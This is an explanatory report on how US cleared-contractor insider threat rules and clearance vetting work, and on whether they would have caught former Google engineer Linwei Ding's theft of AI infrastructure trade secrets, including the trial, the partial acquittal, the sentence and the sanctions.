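# Insider threat programs and continuous vetting tested against thefts of AI trade secrets

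## Security clearances, cleared contractors and trade secrets

Private companies do much of the US government's secret work, which requires access to classified information. Before giving them access, the government vets the company and each employee who will see the material, and it keeps checking both for as long as the work lasts. This arrangement is called the National Industrial Security Program. Its rulebook, the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM), is a federal regulation. Among other things, it requires companies with a clearance to run an insider threat program, which looks for signs that someone may misuse the access their job gives them.

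AI companies have also had trouble with insiders. In the best-known case, a jury in 2026 convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of stealing the company's trade secrets. Ding worked outside the clearance system, as did the employees in most of the other prominent cases. Whether that system's methods would have caught them depends first on which people and which kinds of secret it covers.

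### Classified information and trade secrets

Information is classified only if a government official has determined, under Executive Order 13526 or the Atomic Energy Act, that national security requires protecting it from disclosure, and has marked it accordingly. This definition appears in *Acronyms and Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Information is Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. Only officials with written authority may classify something for the first time, so a company cannot classify its own chip design. When contractors' employees put classification markings on documents, they are carrying over a decision that an official has already made.

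Information can be a trade secret without an official designating it as one. Under the definition in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, in any form. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Information that an employee takes away in memory may also qualify, according to *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California.

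A category called controlled unclassified information lies between the two. The government does not classify this information but still requires people to handle it with care. The eCFR definition excludes information that a company keeps in its own systems and that neither came from the government nor was made for it. A chip design that a company paid for itself, for use in its own data centers, therefore falls outside both government categories, even if a foreign rival wants it. The rule for nuclear weapons is broader. The category called Restricted Data covers all data on their design, manufacture or use, unless the government has removed it from the category. The regulation contains nothing comparable for AI.

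### The two crimes

Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996 by creating two offenses in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, section 1831 (*Economic espionage*) and section 1832. Both list nearly the same acts: stealing a trade secret, copying, downloading or sending it without authorization, or receiving it knowing it was stolen. Both also cover attempts and conspiracies. They differ in what prosecutors must prove about the thief's purpose.

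| | § 1831, economic espionage | § 1832, theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Injury to the owner | No proof needed | The thief must intend it or know of it |
| Link to commerce | No proof needed | The secret relates to a product or service in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce |
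| Maximum for a person | 15 years in prison, a $5 million fine, or both | 10 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Maximum fine for an organization | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Economic espionage differs from ordinary trade secret theft in that the defendant must intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent. A "foreign instrumentality" is any organization that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A state-owned company therefore counts, but a private start-up does not count merely because it is foreign. A "foreign agent" is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government.

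The text of § 1831 makes the required level of state involvement in the theft seem clearer than it is. The Ninth Circuit's *Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, another model jury instruction, advises judges to use it where there is evidence of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. But Vince Chhabria, the trial judge in Ding's case, refused to dismiss the espionage counts for lack of such evidence. Courthouse News reported that he held § 1831 does not require foreign government sponsorship or coordination. Under that reading, a thief who acts alone can be guilty if the thief intends to help a foreign state or knows the theft will do so.

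That state of mind can be hard to prove. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Chhabria threw out Ding's seven convictions under § 1831 for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government. Chhabria let the seven convictions under § 1832 stand, according to the same article. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

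Neither offense requires that the accused hold a security clearance or that the stolen material be classified, though the word "espionage" may suggest otherwise. A charge of economic espionage under § 1831 therefore does not mean that the government had vetted the accused or had any reason to.

### How a company gets a facility clearance

A facility clearance is the government's finding that a company may have access to classified information up to a given level. A company cannot apply for its own clearance. The eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires a government agency or a company that already holds a clearance to sponsor it. The sponsor must identify a legitimate government need (in some cases a foreign government's) that the company cannot meet without access.

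The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the notice that turned the manual into a regulation, describes the usual sequence, which starts with the contract. An agency decides that a piece of work will require access to classified information, which makes the contract a "classified contract". If bidders can compete without seeing anything classified, the agency waits until it has chosen a winner and sponsors only that company for clearance, so it doesn't have to clear every bidder. The company then discloses its foreign ties on a standard form and, if it comes under the Defense Department, signs an agreement to follow the NISPOM and submit to inspection. The contract specifies what is classified about the work.

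The company must also exist under US law, be located in the United States or its territories, have a record of lawful conduct, and not be under foreign ownership or influence to a degree that would endanger classified information. It must name three officials who hold clearances: a senior manager responsible for the facility, a facility security officer, and a senior official for the insider threat program. Other executives and directors do not always need clearances. Under the eCFR's *Procedures*, the government may let the company's board formally exclude them from classified information instead.

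The government considers a parent company and its subsidiary separately for facility clearances, so one part of a large technology company can be cleared while another is not. The government can also end a clearance once the company no longer needs access.

For most companies, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, handles all this. Four other bodies have authority over classified work in industry: the Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. But the Defense Department has the largest share of contractors and, according to its 2020 notice, also served 33 other agencies by agreement. At that time DCSA oversaw about 12,500 cleared entities, counting divisions and branch offices, and decided which of their employees could have clearances.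 Since September 2025 the Defense Department has also used the name Department of War, though the regulation still had the older name in July 2026.

### How an employee gets a personnel clearance

An employee cannot apply independently either. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) requires the employer to start the process by determining that access is essential to the person's tasks on a classified contract. Employers must keep such requests to the minimum and may not use them to build up "a cache of cleared employees". An employer may start the process before a new recruit's first day only if the recruit has accepted a written job offer in writing, and the job must begin within 45 days of the clearance. A company therefore could not use this process to have the government vet its staff as a general precaution.

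The employee then fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, and gives fingerprints. Investigators search automated records and conduct interviews where necessary. Access up to Secret requires one tier of investigation and Top Secret requires another, and some agencies add a polygraph examination. Government officials decide whether to grant the clearance under 13 adjudicative guidelines, which range from foreign influence to personal finances. The employer learns the outcome. Someone at the company may read the questionnaire to check that it is complete, but may not share its contents within the company or use them for anything else, so the employer's security staff cannot search it for warning signs.

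People with a clearance can see classified information only if they have signed a nondisclosure agreement with the government and have a "need-to-know", meaning that their work requires that particular information.

### Why non-citizens are normally ineligible

DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* states that people who are not US citizens do not qualify for a security clearance, even if they are permanent residents. Employers must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access, and applicants who claim citizenship must prove it with original or certified documents.

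The one narrow exception is the Limited Access Authorization. Under the eCFR text, the government may grant it in rare circumstances to a non-citizen with unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently needs, when no US citizen who has or could get a clearance is readily available. It covers information only up to the Secret level, and excludes intelligence information, nuclear weapons data, communications security material and anything a US official has not ruled releasable to the person's own country. For Ding, a Chinese national, to get access this way, a US official would have had to rule the material releasable to China.

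The application procedure is also demanding. Before applying, the employer needs a written disclosure decision or a State Department export license. The official in charge of the program must endorse the application, DCSA must have an approved plan for controlling the technology, and the person undergoes the type of investigation the government uses for Top Secret clearances. The resulting permission covers a single program or project and ends when that work ends, and DCSA does not consider it a clearance.

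### Where the insider threat rules came from

Until the 1990s, each agency set its own security rules for contractors. According to the Department of Defense, an estimated 21 agencies did so, and two of them might require different safes for the same item. The National Industrial Security Program replaced these with a single set of rules, but contractors did not have to look for insider threats until much later.

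In October 2011 President Obama issued Executive Order 13587, on the security of classified computer networks. The order required federal agencies to set up insider threat programs that also covered contractors and licensees with exposure to classified information, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*. DCSA's *Insider Threat* attributes the detailed requirements for industry to the mass shooting at the Washington Navy Yard on September 16, 2013. The change to the NISPOM that followed took effect on May 18, 2016, and that December DCSA's inspectors began checking that contractors had the programs in place.

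At that stage the NISPOM was a manual that bound companies through their contracts. The Defense Department issued it as a federal rule, 32 CFR Part 117, in December 2020, effective February 24, 2021. Contractors had six months to comply with most of it. The rule also brought in the reporting duties of Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3), a directive from the Director of National Intelligence to everyone with a clearance. Commercial theft prompted none of these steps, and the coverage was narrow from early on. The law firm Steptoe pointed out that the manual as amended in 2016 defined an insider as "cleared contractor personnel".

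### What the rules cover

Three mechanisms came out of this history. The company's insider threat program must gather, combine and report information that suggests an insider may do harm. The duty to report requires cleared employees to tell the authorities about such things as foreign travel and contacts, and their employers to pass on unfavorable information about them. Under continuous vetting, the government uses automated checks to repeatedly compare cleared people against criminal, financial and other records.

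All three apply to cleared companies, cleared people and classified information. The NISPOM defines a "contractor" as an organization that holds a facility clearance or its equivalent, so a company could sell the government a lot of unclassified software without being a contractor in this sense. "Cleared employees" are those who hold a personnel clearance or whose application is in progress.

The eCFR text defines insider threat as the chance that an insider will use authorized access, knowingly or not, "to do harm to the national security of the United States". Insiders are cleared contractor personnel with authorized access to any government or company resource. Harm to the company's own information may count, but only "to the extent that the information impacts the contractor or agency's obligations" regarding classified material.

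That definition leaves out every employee without a clearance, whatever they have access to. It also leaves out the ordinary commercial harm that § 1832 mainly addresses, in which the owner of a secret loses its value to a competitor. Whether the definition covers a cleared employee's theft of unclassified AI technology is debatable. The employee is an insider, and a prosecutor or security official might well argue that giving the technology to a rival power harms national security even if it is unclassified. The employer would have to report the theft either way, because the NISPOM treats anything that reflects badly on a cleared employee's integrity or character as "adverse information." If an uncleared colleague copied the same files, the NISPOM would not require the employer to report it.

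## The theft from Google and how it was discovered

Linwei Ding was one of those uncleared employees. For about a year he copied Google's files to a personal account, and for most of 2023 he worked on a start-up in China while Google still employed him. Because he went to trial, the public record is unusually full. The dates below come mostly from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which set out the final charges, and from a long article about the trial in The Wire China, a news magazine about China's economy. The article drew on chat messages and computer logs that prosecutors showed the jury. The jury found that Ding stole trade secrets, and the judge upheld that finding. Neither had to rule on every detail, so some of what follows remains the prosecution's version of events.

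### A search for work in China

Ding grew up in China, moved to California at 23 and earned a master's degree at the University of Southern California. He worked for two chip design companies, Marvell and Cadence, before Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019. His employment agreement barred him from using confidential information for anyone but Google, from keeping copies after he left, and from outside work directly related to Google's business.

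At Google, Ding worked on the software that runs its AI data centers. These contain thousands of specialized chips, some of them graphics processing units (GPUs) that Google buys from another company and others tensor processing units (TPUs) that it designs itself. A large AI model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the training among thousands of them. This technique, called clustering, can cut training time from years to weeks. His job gave him legitimate access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that coordinates them.

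In August 2020 Ding began messaging a recruiter in China on WeChat. The conversation lapsed, then resumed in May 2021, when he sent a résumé. By early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six companies, without success. The delivery company Meituan turned him down because it thought he had too little experience developing GPUs. In April 2022 the recruiter passed on an invitation from the head of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology (Rongshu), a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. Ding and the head of Rongshu spoke by video in May.

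Up to this point, Ding had done nothing to set him apart from many other engineers in Silicon Valley. He had looked for a job, which is lawful and common, and had done so on a private messaging app.

### The uploads

On May 21, 2022, the same month as the video call, Ding uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google Drive account. He had taken many notes in Apple's Notes app since joining the company, and some were harmless, such as a summary of a self-help book. For technical material, he routinely copied text or took screenshots from confidential pages on Google's internal website, pasted them into a note, converted the note to a PDF and uploaded it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, this helped him avoid immediate detection because the copies lacked the identifying details that Google's software checked for.

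Ding made further uploads in June and July. By then, according to The Wire China, he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, including 55 of the 105 that the government later presented as trade secrets. A safeguard that first raised an alarm in August 2022 would therefore have been too late to protect about half of those 105.

The job offer came about three weeks after the first upload. In emails beginning around June 13, Rongshu's head referred to an offer of the chief technology officer's post at 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and stock. Ding accepted and was to start in the fall. In August his new boss sent him a screenshot that mentioned Google's internal website and asked him to tell the software team about it. Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When asked whether confidentiality rules applied, he answered that they covered the documents but not a person's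 knowledge after they left the job, so he knew the documents were confidential. Part of his defense at trial was similarly that he had copied the notes to retain what he had learned.

Ding flew to China on October 29, 2022, and stayed until March 25, 2023. In December he began attending investor meetings for Rongshu. OpenAI had just released ChatGPT, and Rongshu's plans grew quickly. By February he and Rongshu's head were discussing a "Plan C" to buy many Nvidia AI chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. In April 2023 they pitched to three prominent investment firms, none of which invested. One of them, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed technical explanation.

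Prosecutors emphasized this sequence. In closing arguments, Molly Priedeman told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail (Bloomberg Government, *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent*, 2026). The indictment dates his last upload in this series to May 2, 2023, though at trial the government said the theft ended in April. Ding never told Google about Rongshu.

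### A company of his own

Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April and began working on his own. On May 30 he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator founded by Lu Qi, the former head of Microsoft's search engine Bing. Prosecutors said he lied to get in, submitting a video that presented Google's technology as his own product. As a reference he named a Google vice president who had never met him, giving an email address that prosecutors said Ding had created. The day after MiraclePlus asked this "reference" for a call, Ding downloaded a voice-changing program to his work laptop. It is unclear whether the call took place, but he joined the incubator's program at the end of August.

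Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology (Zhisuan), proposed to develop a cluster management system, the software that assigns work to the chips in a large data center. Google's own cluster management system was part of the platform he had worked on. He incorporated Zhisuan in October 2023, with two full-time employees and one part-time employee.

That fall he also began seeking support from the Chinese state. He told Lu that Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan alongside MiraclePlus if Lu took part. He met officials at a government-sponsored industrial zone in Chongqing, and Zhisuan signed a cooperation agreement with a research institute at a university in Sichuan. On November 17 he circulated a presentation that cited national policies promoting AI. Three days later he signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate seven percent of the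 company in exchange for investment. The espionage charges later depended on evidence from these months.

On November 24, 2023, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. According to one of his slides, he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who had built or could build computing platforms with tens of thousands of chips. In another, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" the platform he had worked on at Google and adapt it to conditions in China. The next day, MiraclePlus published a summary with a biography that described his work at Google. Ding was still a Google engineer, and his role as the founder of a Chinese AI company was now public. Google learned of it about five weeks later.

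Ding seems to have understood the risk. During the preparations, he wrote to an employee that he would not dare return to the United States for some time.

### December 2023

Google first noticed one of Ding's uploads while he was still in China. On December 2, he uploaded more files, 66 according to The Wire China, to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the company's investigators suspected that he might be changing jobs and planning to recruit colleagues.

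Meanwhile Ding appeared to be at work in California, because an intern scanned his badge at the entrance to his building on December 4, 6 and 8. She later told Google that he had asked her to do this while he was traveling. At the trial she testified that he had not told her he was going to China to raise money. She also said that employees often swiped badges for each other after Google ordered staff back to the office in 2023. Google had both the badge records and the location of his laptop, but did not notice that they conflicted.

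On December 8 a senior Google investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video call. It was 9 a.m. in California and 1 a.m. in China. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work and that he was not looking for another job. He then signed a statement that he had searched all his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any non-public Google information. Fuller closed the case.

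More than 1,000 confidential files were still in Ding's first account. Google could not search that account, but three weeks later its staff found the whole year of earlier uploads by reviewing Ding's network activity. Google therefore already had the evidence in its own records on the day it accepted his word.

Around this time Ding applied to a government-run talent program in Shanghai, writing that he would help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard. Such programs offer money or other incentives to people who bring research or expertise from abroad. On December 14 he booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for January 7. He also copied the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, a press release on the verdict, dates this to less than two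 weeks before his resignation, so he did it after signing the statement that he had deleted everything.

He returned to California in late December and resigned by email on December 26, giving January 5 as his last day. On December 28 he tried to open a large number of documents on Google's internal website, including some he did not have permission to see.

That night someone outside Google told the company about the Beijing pitch. The indictment dates the discovery to about December 29. The informant's identity is not publicly known. Google suspended Ding's network access within roughly an hour. The next morning he entered the campus with a guest badge and tried repeatedly to log in. He then deleted thousands of PDFs and the voice-changing program from his laptop before Google locked it remotely. Investigators reviewed camera footage from the building entrance and saw the intern scanning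 Ding's badge.

Google collected his laptop and phone from his home on January 4, 2024, and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents discovered that he was booked on a flight to Beijing on January 7 and hurried to get a warrant. They searched his home early on January 6 and took his passport. A week later, they searched his two online accounts under another warrant and found the files.

The tip from outside Google exposed the theft. Google's own monitoring produced one alert that led to an interview, about 18 months after the first upload, and the employee gave a false assurance in that interview.

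### What he took, and what prosecutors did not show

Ding transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*. The government presented 105 of them, about 2,400 pages, as containing trade secrets, which it sorted into seven categories. They covered the design of Google's TPU chips and the systems built from them, its GPU systems, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card. The secrets concerned the hardware and software used to train and run AI models, rather than the models themselves. Priedeman told the jury that, according to the government's experts, the documents would let someone "skip huge parts of the design process" that had taken Google more than ten years.

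Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding sent the trade secrets to anyone, and they did not show that he opened the notes after uploading them to his personal account. This is some evidence that he did neither, because the FBI had seized his devices and searched both accounts. He may still have drawn on the material in conversation or in his pitches. The demonstration video comes closest to a disclosure, though it is not equivalent to handing over the design documents. A MiraclePlus executive watched it, and prosecutors said it showed technology that Google had built.

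Ding's lawyers argued first that the documents were not trade secrets because Google had not taken reasonable measures to protect them. They said that some of the information was already public in patents, that some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice, and that more than 160,000 employees could open many of them. That last claim is hard to reconcile with the indictment's allegation that Google had restricted access to employees whose duties related to the subject.

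Ding's lawyers also disputed his intent. They said he was an engineer preparing to leave his job, as many Silicon Valley founders have been, and had copied personal notes to help him remember his work. "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," his lawyer Grant Fondo told the jury. A defense expert, Steve Novak, found it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that another of his lawyers, Lora Krsulich, distinguished between company rules and criminal law in an opening statement, saying that "you can be a bad employee" and that this is not a crime.

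The defense had a good argument about harm, since no one could point to a product built with Google's secrets. It had more trouble explaining why Ding, if he only wanted to keep his notes, moved the files to his own computer in December, shortly after signing a statement that he had destroyed them.

### The verdict and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they expanded the case to 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted him on all 14. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

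Judge Chhabria had let those charges go to trial, although he said in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. On June 29 he upheld the theft convictions and refused a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had uploaded the secrets to benefit himself and the company he was forming. He deferred ruling on the espionage counts.

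The problem with those counts was timing. The government told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but its evidence that he hoped to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following fall. At a hearing in June, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October.

Prosecutors gave two answers. Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to partner with state bodies as early as May 2022. Priedeman argued that Ding's download of the files to his own computer in December 2023 continued the same crime, which would extend the theft into the period when he was seeking to work with the state. Chhabria doubted this too. He said the theft was complete by April and that the government had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft.

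Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts on August 20. He found no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government or that Ding intended to give anyone in it trade secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted to "make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Chhabria also called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two lawyers, Adams and Brown, concluded in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to benefit a foreign government.

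The acquittal depends heavily on which acts the government called theft and when they took place. Fondo himself told the judge that prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial, by arguing that Ding intended to benefit China when he downloaded the files in December. The ruling therefore does not show that Google's technology would have been kept from state-owned customers, several of which were on Ding's list of prospects, if he had caught his flight.

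### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement on the seven remaining theft counts. According to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026), they argued that Google had suffered no actual loss and cited Chhabria's finding that Ding never built a product from the documents and appeared unable to get his start-up going.

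On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller's MLex report, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000.

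On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and requires sanctions on foreign persons who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their equity or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions on one of the MiraclePlus funds also block its property and prohibit all transactions with it except the import of goods, according to the Treasury entry reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026).

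The department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). This administrative finding does not require the kind of link to the Chinese government that prosecutors had failed to prove. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and promised unspecified "necessary measures".

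Ding is appealing his conviction. Prosecutors can also appeal the acquittal, but they would have to persuade a higher court that a reasonable jury could have found the intent that Chhabria found lacking. When he ruled, the Justice Department had not said whether it would appeal, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*.

### Three questions to ask of each rule

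Each of the clearance system's safeguards can be tested against the dates of the case with three questions. Did the safeguard apply to Ding? If it had applied, would it have given a signal before his first upload on May 21, 2022? If not, would it have given one before he resigned on December 26, 2023?

Only a signal before the first upload could have prevented the theft entirely. A later one could still have limited it, but its value fell quickly, since Ding had uploaded about half of the alleged trade secrets by the end of July 2022 and all of them by early May 2023. After that, a signal could at most have helped Google or the FBI recover the files before Ding used them or left the country. A signal also helps only if someone follows it up properly, and Google closed the case within a week of receiving one in early December 2023.

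None of the three mechanisms applied to Ding. He was a Chinese citizen with US permanent residence, and the files were unclassified, so even a US citizen doing the same work would not have needed a clearance. What the safeguards would have revealed about him is therefore hypothetical and depends on what each one requires people to look for.

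## What a contractor's insider threat program must do

Of the clearance system's three mechanisms, the insider threat program is most like what Google already did for itself. The contractor runs the program with its own staff and records, and the government checks the result. One sentence in the eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires a cleared contractor to maintain a program to "gather, integrate, and report relevant and available information" that points to a potential or actual insider threat. DCSA's current guidance, the *Industrial Security Letter* (2026), details the minimum standards, but it only explains what the rule already requires and has no legal force of its own.

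The word "available" limits the duty to information a company holds or can readily get. The company must put that information together, but the sentence does not require it to search the programs of investor events in Beijing for its employees' names.

### The person in charge and the written plan

The senior manager responsible for a cleared facility must appoint an official to establish and run the program. The official must be an employee, hold a clearance at the facility's level and, except in unusual circumstances, be a US citizen. DCSA also expects the official to have the authority to manage the program. The program depends on records that belong to other departments, and a junior security officer might struggle to obtain them.

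The program official and the facility security officer may be the same person. If they are not, the security officer must be an integral member of the program. A group of related companies may run one program under one official, but each cleared company in the group must appoint that person separately, and the official must give the government a plan for running the program across the group.

The company must also put its procedures in a written plan, and DCSA's training center offers a sample. DCSA's predecessor, the Defense Security Service, issued an *Industrial Security Letter* (2016) when the requirement was new. That letter described the plan's contents more fully than the current one does. It called for the ability to gather information from across the company, from departments such as personnel, security, legal and computer security, and for procedures for those departments to share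 and compile it. The relevant information was anything covered by the 13 adjudicative guidelines that might indicate a threat. The agency expected less of small firms than of large ones, and let contractors self-certify that their plans were current.

Combining records helps because each department sees only part of what an employee does. A manager may know that an engineer has been away for weeks, the security desk may have badge scans that show the engineer at work, and the computer department may have a log of large file transfers. Each fact may look harmless to the department that has it. The 2026 letter no longer lists the departments, but the rule still requires a company to give government investigators its security, cybersecurity and personnel records on an employee under investigation.

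### Training and self-inspection

Everyone who works on the program must have specialized training. The eCFR text lists four subjects: the fundamentals of counterintelligence and security, procedures for responding to a suspected insider threat, the laws on collecting and using records about employees, and privacy and civil liberties. Under the 2016 letter, new program staff had 30 days to complete the training. The 2026 letter requires it once and sets no such deadline.

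Other cleared employees must receive awareness training before they first see classified information, and every year after that. The training covers how adversaries recruit insiders, which behavior may be a warning sign and how to report it. The company must have a way to verify who has completed it. Employees without clearances don't have to attend, so at a cleared company that did only the minimum, an uncleared intern might never have been told to report a colleague's request to scan that colleague's badge.

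At least once a year the company must inspect its own security program, including the insider threat program, and write a formal report of what it found and how it resolved the problems. It keeps the report for DCSA until after the next government inspection. The senior manager then certifies in writing that the inspection took place, the company has taken corrective action, and management fully supports the program. Much of the routine assurance that the system works therefore comes from companies' statements about themselves.

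### Monitoring only on classified systems

User activity monitoring means recording what people do on a computer system to detect misuse and trace it to an individual. The federal government first required it of its own agencies. According to *Insider Threat Overlays* (2019), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, a 2012 White House memorandum required agencies to monitor and audit what users did on classified networks.

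The NISPOM applies the same limit to industry. Its section on information systems applies to contractor systems that create, store, process or distribute classified information. The company must have policies for monitoring these systems, either automatically or manually, and for sharing what it learns. It must protect the resulting logs and give only specially trusted users access to them. The 2016 letter also refers to monitoring "on classified information systems". The 2026 letter does not mention monitoring, although the rule still requires it.

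This requirement does not cover a contractor's ordinary corporate network, even if that network holds the company's most valuable designs. Many contractors monitor that network for their own reasons, but one that left it entirely unwatched could still comply. Some cleared facilities have no system on site that the requirement would cover. *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reports that about 8,000 cleared facilities hold no classified material or classified computer systems, because their staff see such material only at government sites or other contractors' premises.

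### How DCSA inspects a program

DCSA calls its inspections security reviews. Defense Department guidance generally calls for one every 12 or 18 months, but DCSA decides the timing. It usually gives notice but may arrive unannounced. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, its staff examine the company's internal procedures, discuss how an adversary might approach that facility, and check whether the company has fixed earlier problems. They then rate the facility superior, commendable, satisfactory, marginal or unsatisfactory.

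Reviewers check that an insider threat program has the minimum elements: the official, the training, the controls on classified systems, and procedures to gather and report information. DCSA has also described plans to judge a program's maturity under five headings, including user activity monitoring and the analysis of combined information, but its May 2026 letter contains only the minimum standards.

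DCSA gives a company with weaknesses a timetable for fixing them, based on its rating, and follows up. It also notifies the prime contractor when it finds marginal or unsatisfactory conditions at a subcontractor. If the problems are serious enough, DCSA can invalidate or revoke the facility clearance. A company that loses its eligibility must return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed. These penalties matter most to firms that depend on classified work.

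DCSA considers 99 percent of facilities to be in "general conformity", meaning that reviewers found no critical or systemic vulnerabilities and no serious security issues. These facilities earn at least a satisfactory rating. But the agency reviews most facilities less often than it should. In fiscal year 2023 it was responsible for reviewing 9,611 facilities and completed 3,618 reviews. The number rose to 4,634 in fiscal year 2025, but GAO still describes DCSA as conducting less than 40 percent of the inspections required of it. DCSA officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for every year a review is late, so a good rating from several years ago is weak evidence about a program today.

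Lack of staff is a large part of the problem. In fiscal year 2025, DCSA had 479 people for industrial security and spent $163 million on it, while it has been spending well over $1 billion a year on vetting individuals. In June 2025, the center that oversees many of the facilities without classified material on site had 11 government employees and 47 contractors. DCSA's field staff criticized this center in all 12 of GAO's focus groups. The Defense Department accepted GAO's four recommendations and gave GAO plans for carrying them out in August 2026. One of the plans would adjust the timetable for reviews according to risk, so the gap between required and completed inspections could close partly because the department requires fewer inspections.

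As of September 2025, contractors had 1,032 open vulnerabilities, GAO's term for exploitable weaknesses that break the rules. Procedures, including those of insider threat programs, accounted for 231, the most of any category. Training and briefings, including insider threat briefings, came second with 204. GAO did not count insider threat programs separately, so it is unclear how many of the vulnerabilities involved those programs. These figures measure compliance, so they would not include a case in which a well-documented program overlooked a thief.

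The Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD Component Insider Threat Reporting* (2022) covered reports that the department's own components sent to its central analysis center, so it is not evidence about contractors.

### Google's controls

The rules did not apply to Ding's work, but Google had many of the same controls. The U.S. Department of Justice listed them in the indictment to show that Google had taken the reasonable measures that trade secret law requires. Prosecutors therefore had an interest in presenting the controls favorably, and their account describes how the controls were meant to work.

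| | NISPOM minimum | Google, according to the indictment |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Cleared employees | All employees |
| Training | Before access to classified information, then yearly | On joining, then periodically, with extra sessions for some sensitive projects |
| Monitoring | Systems that handle classified information | The corporate network, including transfers to outside cloud storage |
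| Combining records | Relevant and available information from across the company | Badge, login and location records in one database |
| Outside inspection | DCSA security reviews | None mentioned |

Google's data loss prevention system monitored and logged certain data transfers into and out of the company's network. Google also logged employees' transfers to services such as Google Drive and Dropbox. It required each device to be identified before connecting to the network, and employees to log in with two-factor authentication.

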